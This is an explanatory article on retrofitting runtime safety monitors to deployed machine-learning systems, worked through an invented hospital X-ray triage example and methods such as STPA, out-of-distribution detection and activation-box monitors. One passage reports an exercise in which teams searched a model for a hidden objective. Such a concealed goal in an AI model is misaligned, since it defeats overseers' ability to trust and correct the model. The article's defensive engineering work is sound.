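# Adding safety monitors to AI systems already in use, and keeping them working

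## What a safety monitor is and why it is added late

A safety monitor is a mechanism that an organisation adds alongside an AI model. It checks the model's inputs, internal signals, outputs or effects while the model runs, and it can raise an alarm or block an action. The idea comes from dependability engineering, the study of how machines stay safe when some part fails, where it also has names such as safety kernel and safety bag. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a mobile robot that must not collide with people on a factory floor. A laser measures the distance to any obstacle, and the monitor stops the robot when that distance falls to the robot's braking distance. The monitor is reliable because it is simple, and it needs no knowledge of the robot's task.

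Machine learning makes such checks harder to build. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to identify them, which a laser cannot do, and a monitor that stopped the car for every object would make it nearly unusable. Often the learned model is the only component that can make this kind of distinction, so there is nothing independent to compare it with. Testing before release does not make up for the missing check, for reasons Ferreira and colleagues give. A model learns from examples, so nobody has written down exactly where it should work. Engineers find its predictions hard to trace, and they cannot test every image it might receive. A neural network can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so its unadjusted confidence score is a poor alarm.

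### The model, the system and the people responsible

A model is one part of an AI system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and practitioner sources, describes a model as a mathematical function that learns patterns from data and then makes predictions on new data. The rest of the system includes the scanner or camera that feeds the model, the software that prepares the input, the screen that shows the result and the routines of the staff who act on it. A monitor is also part of the system, so an organisation can add one without changing the model. The line between model and system is not always clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company challenged by privacy regulators, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of face data.

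The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the model or the product containing it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or an airline. The operator is the person who supervises or uses the system when it acts, such as the radiologist on shift. The EU's AI Act instead uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act also counts an organisation as a provider if it has a system developed for it, so a hospital group that commissions a model may be both its provider and its deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that it takes careful analysis to determine how involved an organisation must be in the development to count as a provider.

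*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work after release between developers and adopting organisations. Developers should track the product's stability and its drift, meaning a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that makes earlier test results unreliable. Adopting organisations should look after the safety of the clinical workflow. This division assumes that the two can share data, but the paper notes that data silos may prevent this.

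### An invented X-ray service

In this invented example, a hospital group uses a purchased model to sort 1,000 chest X-rays a day into urgent and routine. Twenty are actually urgent, and the model misses 2 of them. It labels 884 X-rays routine, including those 2.

| | Model calls it urgent | Model calls it routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly routine | 98 | 882 | 980 |
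| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The 98 needless urgent calls waste reading time. The 2 misses are dangerous because those patients wait in the ordinary queue with an urgent condition. There is real pressure to buy such a product. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the United Kingdom and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that had waited more than 30 days for a report.

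Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, which staff often learn late or never. The catch rate is the share of the model's dangerous errors that the monitor flags. The residual hazard is the share of all cases in which the model makes a dangerous error and the monitor does not flag it. Without a monitor, this hospital's residual hazard is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. The availability cost is the share of all cases in which the model is right but the monitor stops or flags its result. The fallback is what the system or its staff do after an alarm, such as having a radiologist read the case immediately. A monitor that flagged every routine result would have a catch rate of 100% but an availability cost of 88.2%, because out of every 1,000 cases it would send 882 correct results back to the people the model was meant to relieve.

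### Two activities called monitoring

Engineers and quality teams often mean different things by "monitoring". In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use "monitor" to mean something that checks each input and output as it passes and can immediately trigger a protective action. Naveed and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean continuously collecting and analysing data from a working system to measure its performance over weeks, so that engineers learn when its behaviour has changed.

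Only a check on the individual case can help the patient whose image is being read. Such a check can catch an error only when the case shows some sign of a problem. The image may be unlike the model's training data (an out-of-distribution input), the conditions may fall outside those stated for the model's use (its operating domain), or a second model may disagree with the first.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to find bleeding in head scans and ran them beside a commercial product whose internals they could not see. They used the level of agreement between the models and the product as a measure of confidence. The product was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. In 138 of those cases, nearly a quarter of the errors, all five models agreed with the wrong answer. Most of these cases involved very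 faint bleeding or features that closely resemble bleeding.

Language models that check other language models can miss failures in a similar way. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) report that across eight designs, such checkers detected added or altered content well but did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. Because a checker cannot refer a failure it does not recognise, Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to review a random sample of unflagged cases, which is a task for the second kind of monitoring.

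Measurement over weeks can reveal problems that no single case shows, such as a slow fall in accuracy after a change of scanner, a group of patients whom the model serves badly, or a monitor that has consistently missed the same kind of error. But it comes too late to help the patients in the sample, and it needs ground truth. The radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) mostly got ground truth by comparing the model's results with the radiologist's report by hand, after the event. Nash and colleagues point out that this comparison is impossible for images the model labels normal if no radiologist reads them. They suggest that radiologists keep reporting a random selection of those images.

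When errors are rare, a change in the error rate takes a long time to detect from any such sample. Suppose radiologists in the invented hospital group read only a random 50 of the 884 routine images each day. The sample would contain a missed urgent case about once every nine days. If the model's misses doubled to 4 a day, it would contain one every four or five days, and weeks could pass before anyone could tell the change from chance. Overall accuracy would fall only from 900 correct results in 1,000 to 898.

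One mechanism can serve both purposes. Fang and colleagues propose tracking their agreement levels by day, week and month, since a shift in the pattern may indicate a change in the product's performance. This needs no ground truth, but it has the same blind spots as the five models that produce the agreement levels.

### The state of the field: NIST AI 800-4

The broadest recent survey of how organisations monitor AI after release is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops included 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium, which makes 216, although the report also gives a figure of more than 250 participants.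 Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme.

The sorting produced six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the quality of the system's outputs and its transparency to users. Security monitoring covers vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring covers breaches of laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide effects on human flourishing. For example, a missed urgent X-ray would fall under functionality, and radiologists skipping the routine queue because they trust the model would fall under human factors.

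The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still "nascent". Participants did not agree on who should monitor, how often, or against what baseline. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" On functionality, they complained more about how to measure than about what to measure, and they named missing ground truth as a barrier. The categories also reflect the lack of common terms. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, and none of the six categories distinguishes a check that can block a dangerous output from a figure in a monthly report.

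The document reports what practitioners told NIST, based on notes rather than recordings, and it tests no methods. Its literature search ended in June 2025, and it focuses mainly on generative AI. It is enough to establish that people in the field lack agreed methods, but not to show which existing methods work.

### Why monitors arrive after deployment

Many products reach the deployer without any plan for monitoring them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Buyers also cannot count on the provider to add monitoring later. Some of the 16 radiologists in Chow and colleagues' study said that vendors could not meaningfully monitor their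 own product, or had no clear process to share. The sample is small and consists of people interested in AI, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. A participant in the NIST workshops gave a financial reason, saying that without demand from customers there is no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature.

Organisations that build their own models also add monitoring late. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a team at the Mayo Clinic that has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 but has only recently focused more on monitoring them. They found few reports of practical experience to learn from.

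In other cases the model stays the same but the conditions around it change. Chow and colleagues mention new scanning equipment, new scanning protocols and the sudden shift in disease prevalence during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model may also be unsuited to a hospital from the start. One review that Chow and colleagues cite found that the American patients whose data trained medical deep learning models came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York. A hospital elsewhere may find from its first results that the published accuracy does not hold for its patients.

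A new legal duty can also force an organization to add a monitor. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the AI Act's requirements start to apply to one large class of high-risk systems. An incident is the most visible trigger and probably the least dependable. Nash and colleagues note that staff report few adverse events with medical devices, so a hospital that waits for an incident report may go through many missed cases first.

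### When another remedy is better

A monitor is meant to catch a model's errors, but it doesn't stop the model from making them. Before adding one, deployers should ask whether they can remove or avoid the errors instead.

Retraining is better when the errors are systematic, someone has collected correctly labelled examples of them, and the organisation has the right and the means to change the model. A buyer usually has neither the right nor the means, and can only press the provider to make the change. Retraining also takes time, and the new version may make new errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that assessors compare any changed system with the version it replaces, using cases that were not used to develop it. A monitor can provide protection while the new version is being trained and tested.

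Restricting how a model is used works when its errors cluster under conditions staff can recognise in advance. If both daily misses in the X-ray service came from portable machines, the hospital could send portable images straight to a radiologist and keep the model for the rest. Such a rule is cheap and easy to explain. It does little to prevent errors scattered among ordinary images, and Dario and colleagues stress that a model can fail even when it is well within its stated operating conditions.

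Withdrawing a model is right when its errors are serious, no signal identifies them in advance, and no fallback could act in time. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask deployers to write the criteria for reversal before release and to apply them when clinical performance falls short, even if the automated scores are improving. But withdrawal can also cause harm. Without the model, the hospital group would read its 1,000 images in order of arrival, and all 20 urgent patients would wait their turn instead of 2. Deployers therefore have to compare the model with what would replace it, and an overstretched reading room may be a poor replacement.

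The remaining errors are those that the deployer cannot prevent by retraining the system or restricting its use, but that show some sign in the individual case while there is still time to act. Even for these, a monitor may not be worthwhile. When 5% of patients had bleeding and the commercial product reported none, the monitor that Fang and colleagues built raised false alarms in 1.4% of cases for a relative gain in accuracy of 0.41%. They concluded that the burden outweighed the benefit. They weighted a missed haemorrhage and a needless second look equally, which few hospitals would accept. Still, urgent cases make up only 2% of the images in the X-ray service, and the rarer the dangerous error, the more correct results a monitor is likely to interrupt for each error it catches.

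## Finding out what can go wrong and what can be changed

A deployer cannot monitor a model that it does not know it is running, so the first step is an inventory, which many organisations would struggle to write. One obstacle to monitoring that Rao and colleagues list is that an employer may not know which AI systems its staff use, some of them on personal devices. Suppliers also put AI into equipment that organisations buy for other reasons. The most detailed official advice on this for industry is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology is the computer systems that run physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water treatment works. Some operational technology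 devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

CISA asks owners to list every AI component and the components that rely on it. These links matter because an error in one component can affect those that rely on it. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review of AI at nine stages of a radiology department's work, describes how an incomplete referral can cause software to pick the wrong scanning protocol, and how rushed scanning slots produce blurred images that later models have to process.

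For the invented X-ray service, the entry would give the model's exact version, the machines that supply its images, the software that prepares them and the patients the provider intends it for. It would also name the decision the model informs, which is the order in which radiologists read the images. Staff should check this by watching people work. If ward doctors can see the label, some may take "routine" to mean "normal" and send a patient home. The model would then also be informing decisions about discharge, which are more dangerous than the one the hospital bought it for.

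### Working back from the harm

A hazard analysis starts from an injury and works back to what a monitor would have to do to prevent it. For example, the model misses 2 urgent X-rays each day, and a patient with a collapsed lung might get worse while the image waits in the ordinary queue. The output that leads to this harm is the label "routine" on an urgent image. The label looks exactly like the 882 correct ones, so the radiologists have no reason to open that image first.

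The next step is to list the conditions that make the wrong label more likely. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays*, a trade press report, shows an X-ray with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) partly hidden behind the heart. The triage system missed it and ranked the image as normal. Metal can also make errors more likely. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes a product for detecting bleeding in head scans that worked less well in neurosurgical patients with implanted devices. Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, includes an appendix on misdiagnosis in children when a hospital uses a product outside its intended purpose.

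These conditions need different monitors. The hospital's records include a patient's age, so a simple rule can catch a child's X-ray. The records don't include whether a shadow lies behind the heart, so only a monitor that examines the image could detect one.

The next thing to find out is how much time is left to intervene. Suppose the group's clinicians want a radiologist to open every urgent image within 60 minutes of the exposure. The model takes 5 minutes to label it, and a radiologist may need 30 minutes to finish other work and turn to a flagged case. That leaves 25 minutes for the monitor. A monitor that checks the day's images overnight would miss this limit even if it caught every error.

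Without a monitor, the wait can be long. GSTT CSC's *CSC018 CXR*, a project page from Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, states that chest X-rays often go unreported for days and that some never get a report. HSSIB's *Investigation report*, from the body that investigates patient safety in England, describes a 76-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors diagnosed a heart attack and moved her to a cardiac ward. The report on her chest X-ray, which identified a possible lung cancer, was not completed until 12 days after the X-ray. No AI was involved, but the case shows why an alarm has to reach whoever is caring for the patient now, because the department that ordered the image may no longer be responsible for the patient.

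The group can now write the requirement. The monitor must examine every image that the model labels routine, alert the duty radiologist within 25 minutes of the label, and report any image that it could not check. The requirement also needs a minimum catch rate and a limit on needless alarms, both of which depend on how much extra reading the radiologists can do.

### What STPA adds

Hospitals already have a common way to organise this work, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail and gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, applied it to a generic imaging workflow in which an AI system might, for example, look for lesions and a physician interprets its output. They multiplied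 the scores for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability:

| Cause of a faulty AI output | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Input outside the model's valid range | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A monitor can lower the detectability score in the fourth column. Cutting the last row's score from 10 to 5 would reduce the product from 240 to 120. But the scores are expert judgements, and multiplying them can hide how severe a failure is. A frequent nuisance with scores of 8, 3 and 10 would also come to 240, so a team should look at severity separately.

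FMEA also starts from a failure, but accidents can happen when nothing fails. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, class the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an accident with no component failures. The lander's software was meant to cut the engines when sensors on the legs detected the ground. Engineers had started that software early to spread the load on the processor. The sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded, and the software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up.

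Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for accidents of this kind. They treat safety as a control problem and ask who or what acts on a process, and on what information. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for people using it on real projects, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts its four steps to AI.

The analyst first names the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system they can influence. For the X-ray service, the loss is avoidable injury, and the hazard is an urgent image that waits more than 60 minutes. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows each controller, the actions it takes and the feedback it gets. The drawing for the X-ray service shows a gap, because the model sets the reading order but there is no feedback on a wrong "routine" label until a radiologist reads the image,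 when it may be too late.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways an action can be unsafe: nobody provides it when it is needed; providing it causes the hazard; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Rismani and colleagues describe each unsafe action in five parts. For the missed X-ray, the triage model (source) fails to provide (type) the urgent label (action) when the image shows a collapsed lung (context), and the image then waits too long (link to the hazard).

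The other ways reveal problems that a list of model errors would miss. A correct urgent label could arrive after the worklist software has already filed the image as routine. If a technician sends the image again, the second copy could lose its urgent label. The 98 images needlessly labeled urgent could delay review of the 18 labeled correctly. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes of each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a doctor's mistaken belief about what a label means.

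*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and a related method to analyse a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards came from timing mismatches, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, without any component failing. The robot was a research prototype, so the analysis does not show how often such hazards injure people in hospitals.

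STPA takes more effort than filling in a table of scores. For an insulin-dosing system, the lead analyst in Rismani and colleagues' study met with two researchers every month for eight months. Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the developers, and they consider access to design decisions essential to the analysis. A hospital that buys a sealed product may not get that access, but it can still draw the control structure around the product because it knows its own staff and worklists.

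### What the deployer can reach

A requirement is only useful if the deployer can build a monitor that meets it, which depends on how much of the system the deployer can observe. Each level in the table includes the monitors in the rows above it. Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes while producing its answer, and weights are the numbers it learned in training.

| Access | Monitors it permits | Use in the X-ray service |
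|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Limits on permitted outputs or actions; counts of outputs over time | Alert staff when urgent labels move far from the usual 116 a day |
| Inputs and scores | Checks on input quality and operating domain; detectors for out-of-distribution inputs; a second model; thresholds on the model's score | Have a second model examine the 884 routine images |
| Internal activations | Detectors that compare a case's activations with those of known cases | Flag a routine image whose activations resemble those of past misses |
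| Weights and training data | Altered or retrained copies whose disagreement signals doubt; direct comparison of an input with the training data | Flag an image from a kind of patient missing from the training data |

Outputs alone allow few checks on the individual patient, but a hospital usually has the inputs too, because the images come from its own machines. It can check those images even if the provider shares no scores, as Fang and colleagues did with their five models for head scans.

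A commercial product for checking chest X-rays shows how much this level allows. *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, a summary from the European Society of Radiology, describes how the product checked 25,104 X-rays from two institutions after radiologists had authorised their reports. It helped identify clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1% of them, or about 25 images. In the invented service, however, the product would have to run before the radiologist's report to help a patient stuck in the queue.

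The lower rows are harder for a buyer to reach. A deployer without the training data can build an out-of-distribution detector from its own archive, but the detector will flag images that differ from the archive, which may not be the ones that differ from the training data. If the hospital has always X-rayed children but the provider never trained on them, the detector will not flag a child's image as unusual. Some problems may be impossible to find without the training data. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise where teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

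### What the contract must secure

Contracts can widen this access, and they determine whether a monitor keeps working after the provider changes something. Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to share their robustness tests and the risk evaluations behind a product's approval. Without these, they argue, the user has to assume the worst possible risk, which is why the model in their example scored 10 for lack of detectability.

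The deployer also needs logs. CISA recommends recording timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish it from ordinary users and machines. Each entry should also include the model's version so that staff can tell which version made an error. Rao and colleagues found that systems spread over many servers produce fragmented logs, and that logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent. The contract should therefore specify who keeps which records and in what form the other party may see them.

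The provider should give the deployer enough notice of every update to test it, since a monitor tuned to the old version's scores may make errors on the new one. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. CISA says vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as ordinary security flaws.

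To test an update, the deployer needs a copy of the model that it can run separately from live work. CISA advises testing on separate infrastructure before moving anything into production. At 2 misses a day, a month of the hospital group's stored images contains about 60 misses. If radiologists have reviewed those images, the group can run them through a test copy in an afternoon and see which misses the monitor catches.

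CISA also wants contracts to specify when AI features can be switched on or off, and to give control to the organisation using them. For the X-ray service, this means the duty manager can switch off the labels at night without calling the provider, and images still reach the worklist when the labels are off.

All this is easier to get before signing a contract than afterwards. A hospital halfway through a contract may have to wait for renewal and, until then, rely on monitors that need only its own images. In England, it can also use the formal risk process. NHS England's *National Imaging Registry (NIR) Supplier Deployment Safety Case (Template)* refers to two clinical risk standards, DCB 0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB 0160 for its deployment and use, and to a hazard log for the second. That log is a sensible place to record the missed-X-ray hazard and any information the provider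 has refused to supply.

### Hazards that the monitor brings with it

A safety check can cause an accident while working as designed. Thomas (2018) describes the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. The aircraft's software blocked its braking systems until certain conditions indicated that the plane was on the ground, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut. The plane landed on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The wheel brakes were unavailable for 4 seconds and reverse thrust for 9. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

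The designers of the check had assumed an ordinary landing. Anyone adding a monitor should run the hazard analysis again with the monitor in the diagram, and ask what it will do when the assumptions behind it fail. Stefanakos and colleagues used five guide words for this: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the alarm in the X-ray service, these could mean an alarm that never arrives, one raised without cause, one that reaches the worklist before the image does and gets discarded, one that comes after the 25 minutes, and one attached to the wrong patient. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes to look for, including delayed feedback, missing communication between controllers and conflicting control actions. Control actions could conflict in the hospital if the monitor moved an image to the front of the queue just as the model's software moved it back.

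Delay is most serious when the monitor must check the model's actions before they are carried out. CISA points out that AI systems may not meet the strict timing limits of industrial equipment, and that this matters more when they help control it. A monitor that holds each command until it has been checked delays every command, including safe ones, by the time the check takes.

Shared parts can make the model and the monitor fail together. If the same software crops every image before both receive it, a faulty crop can remove the collapsed lung from both copies. If they share a server, a surge of images can slow both at once, and a memory fault in the monitor could crash a model that was working well. The network is also shared. In a fictional example of an AI system for maintaining a generator, CISA requires that data collection not push the network above 80% of its bandwidth.

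A crashed monitor produces no alarms, and neither does a working monitor with nothing to report, so staff need another way to tell them apart. The monitor can send a regular signal whose absence triggers an alert, but a program can keep sending that signal after its detector has stopped working. A stronger test is to give the monitor, several times a day, a stored image that should always raise an alarm.

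Even a working monitor can make the remaining misses more dangerous, because an urgent X-ray that both the model and the monitor miss could wait longer than it would have without the monitor. Radiologists who trust the monitor may let the ordinary queue grow, and each false alarm pushes the unflagged images further back.

The last new hazard is that each connection a monitor uses to receive data or send alarms gives attackers another possible way in. An attacker could silence the monitor to hide an attack, or trigger it to stop the service. CISA prefers designs in which the protected network pushes data out to an AI system without giving that system standing access. This suits a monitor that only alerts people. A monitor that blocks actions has to send a command back, so the deployer should either place it inside the protected network or limit the return path to a single permitted command,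 such as "stop". CISA also judges that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology, which would rule them out as blocking monitors in a plant.

The guidance is voluntary and includes no tests of the measures it recommends. It covers AI systems in general, but most of its warnings apply equally to a monitor that uses a learned model. According to the guidance, adding an AI system to an existing network inevitably creates new ways for the whole network to fail. It recommends that owners cover these failures in their safety and incident procedures, including how staff can bypass or replace the AI system. For a monitor, that means deciding before installation whether the X-ray model may keep running while its monitor is down, and checking whether adding the monitor requires a regulator's approval.

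## Choosing a monitor for perception, prediction and control models

Once a deployer knows which hazard a monitor must catch and which parts of the system are accessible, it has to decide what the monitor will examine. Four types of monitor are suited to models that interpret images or other sensor signals (perception), estimate a future event or risk (prediction) or steer a machine (control). Models that write text or act as software agents need different checks.

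| Monitor | What it reads | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain rules | Records about the case, other sensors | Use outside the stated conditions | Errors in ordinary conditions |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The input | Inputs unlike the training data | Errors on ordinary-looking inputs |
| Detector of the model's own errors | The model's scores, activations or outputs | Signs that the model is handling a case in an unusual way | Errors that look like correct results from inside the model |
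| Limit on actions | The planned action and the state of the machine | Actions that would lead to a dangerous state | Harm that the limit does not measure |

Dario and colleagues use the first three rows to sort monitors for perception models. The limit on actions comes from control engineering.

### Rules for the operating domain

A rule compares recorded facts about a case with fixed limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules for an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing site. A model detects people in images from a camera under the aircraft. The monitor accepts the model's results only when the aircraft is 20 to 50 metres above the ground, flying at no more than 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical and the aircraft inside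 a permitted area. In the flight tests, a drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins stood in for people.

Each limit has a practical reason. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the image, tilt changes a person's outline, and the camera would see trees, cars and houses beyond the airfield. The team based the limits on its training data and engineering judgement, so they do not mark the exact point where the model starts to fail.

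Even a simple rule can go wrong if it uses the wrong measurement. The drone's position sensor gave its height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, not above the ground, so the team had to subtract the terrain height, taken from a map, before checking the result against the limit.

In the X-ray service, rules could check the body part, the type of machine and the patient's age. They would catch an abdominal image sent by mistake, but not a collapsed lung that the model missed in an adult X-rayed on an approved machine. They also wouldn't catch a wrong date of birth.

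An alarm raised only when a moving vehicle leaves its operating domain may come too late. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that learn to predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its domain. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) likewise requires a monitor to predict safety violations early enough for the system or its user to act.

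### Detectors for unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of unusual input because they call for different defences. Fog or a faulty sensor changes how an image looks but not what it shows. An overturned truck is a familiar object in an unfamiliar position. If the model has no category for dogs, a dog on the road is a new kind of object, and the model cannot give a correct answer. An attacker can also alter an ordinary image to make the model fail with high confidence.

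One of the simplest detectors sets quantile limits on image properties. Torens and colleagues chose four properties after interviewing experts, and Dario and colleagues later used the same ones. The procedure is:

1. Compute the brightness of each training image by converting it to greyscale and dividing the mean pixel value by 255.
2. Compute its saturation by converting it to a colour format that separates hue, saturation and brightness, then dividing the mean saturation by 255.
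3. Compute its entropy, which is low when contrast is low. If p(i) is the share of greyscale pixels with value i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i). Divide it by 8, the largest possible value for 256 levels of grey.
4. Compute the amount of edges by applying a Laplace filter, which responds where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and taking the share of pixels whose filtered value is at least 25.
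5. For each property, fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to the training values. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outer 1%.
6. In service, compute the four values for each new image and flag it if any value falls outside its limits.

The method is fast and needs neither the model's internals nor ground truth. But X-rays are grey, so the hospital would have to replace saturation with another property. The method could also flag up to 8% of ordinary images, or about 70 of the 884 routine X-rays a day, if it uses four properties and each cuts off 1% of those images at each end.

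Separate limits can also miss odd combinations. An image might have ordinary brightness and an ordinary amount of edges, but a pairing of the two that never occurs in the training data. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the properties vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of property values for the new image, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each property varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose brightness and edges have a correlation of 0.9. An image two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. If it is instead two below average on edges, the distance is about 8.9, although separate limits on each property would treat the two images alike. The monitor flags images whose distance exceeds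 a cut-off.

None of these properties describes what an image shows. A detector that responds to content has to learn from example images. One such detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images and then rebuilds them. It accurately rebuilds images that resemble its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the original image is unfamiliar.

### Why an unusual input is different from an error

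Out-of-distribution detection assumes that a model works on data like its training data and fails on other data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is only a rough guide. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model answers correctly, and a safety monitor should flag inputs outside that scope. An out-of-distribution detector instead flags inputs outside the range of the training data, which only partly overlap with the inputs the monitor should flag.

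A model can generalise, or answer correctly on inputs unlike its training data. When Guérin and colleagues slightly brightened a set of test pictures, a model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged every brightened picture would have stopped about four correct answers for each error. A model can also fail on an input that closely resembles its training data, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs will let that error through even when it works as intended.

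To measure the second problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They mixed ordinary test images with unusual ones, had the detector flag exactly the unusual ones, and counted how many of the model's errors it caught. They tested 27 combinations of data and two neural networks. When the unusual images came from categories the model did not know, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse on images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and on adversarial attacks.

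These percentages depend heavily on what share of the test images come from unknown categories. Suppose a model errs on 5% of familiar images and on every image from an unknown category. With 1,000 images of each kind, a detector that flags all the unknown images and no familiar ones catches 1,000 of 1,050 errors, or 95%. With 1,000 familiar images and only 10 unknown ones, it catches 10 of 60, or 17%. A hospital's daily images are closer to the second mixture.

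The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that the ranking changed when the monitors were scored on catching errors instead of unusual inputs. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what share of the model's errors its monitor catches, because a high score for spotting unusual images doesn't measure that.

### Detectors of the model's own errors

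Other monitors look for signs of failure in the model's outputs. The simplest flags a case when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns their raw outputs into scores that add up to 1, and the monitor uses the highest score as the measure of confidence. It needs only these scores, but it misses errors made with high confidence. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) plots the scores of a model trained to recognize three categories of clothing. Most images from a fourth category scored close to 1 for one of the three.

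Henzinger and colleagues proposed a monitor that reads the activations inside the network. It assumes that inputs of the same class produce similar activations in the layers near the output. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer near the output and run the labelled training data through the model.
2. Keep only the inputs that the model classified correctly, and store the layer's activations for each one.
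3. Within each class, group similar activations into clusters. Henzinger and colleagues add clusters until another one barely improves the fit.
4. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.
5. In service, note the class that the model predicts for a new input and the layer's activations.
6. Accept the prediction if all the activations lie inside at least one box for that class. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

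In a small example, the monitored layer has two neurons. Five training inputs of one class give values from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second, and these ranges form a box. If the model assigns a new input to this class and its activations are 0.03 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the result. If they are 0.05 and 0.31, it raises an alarm because the first value is too high. Engineers can reduce such alarms by enlarging the box around its centre. Here, they would have to enlarge it by half to include the second point.

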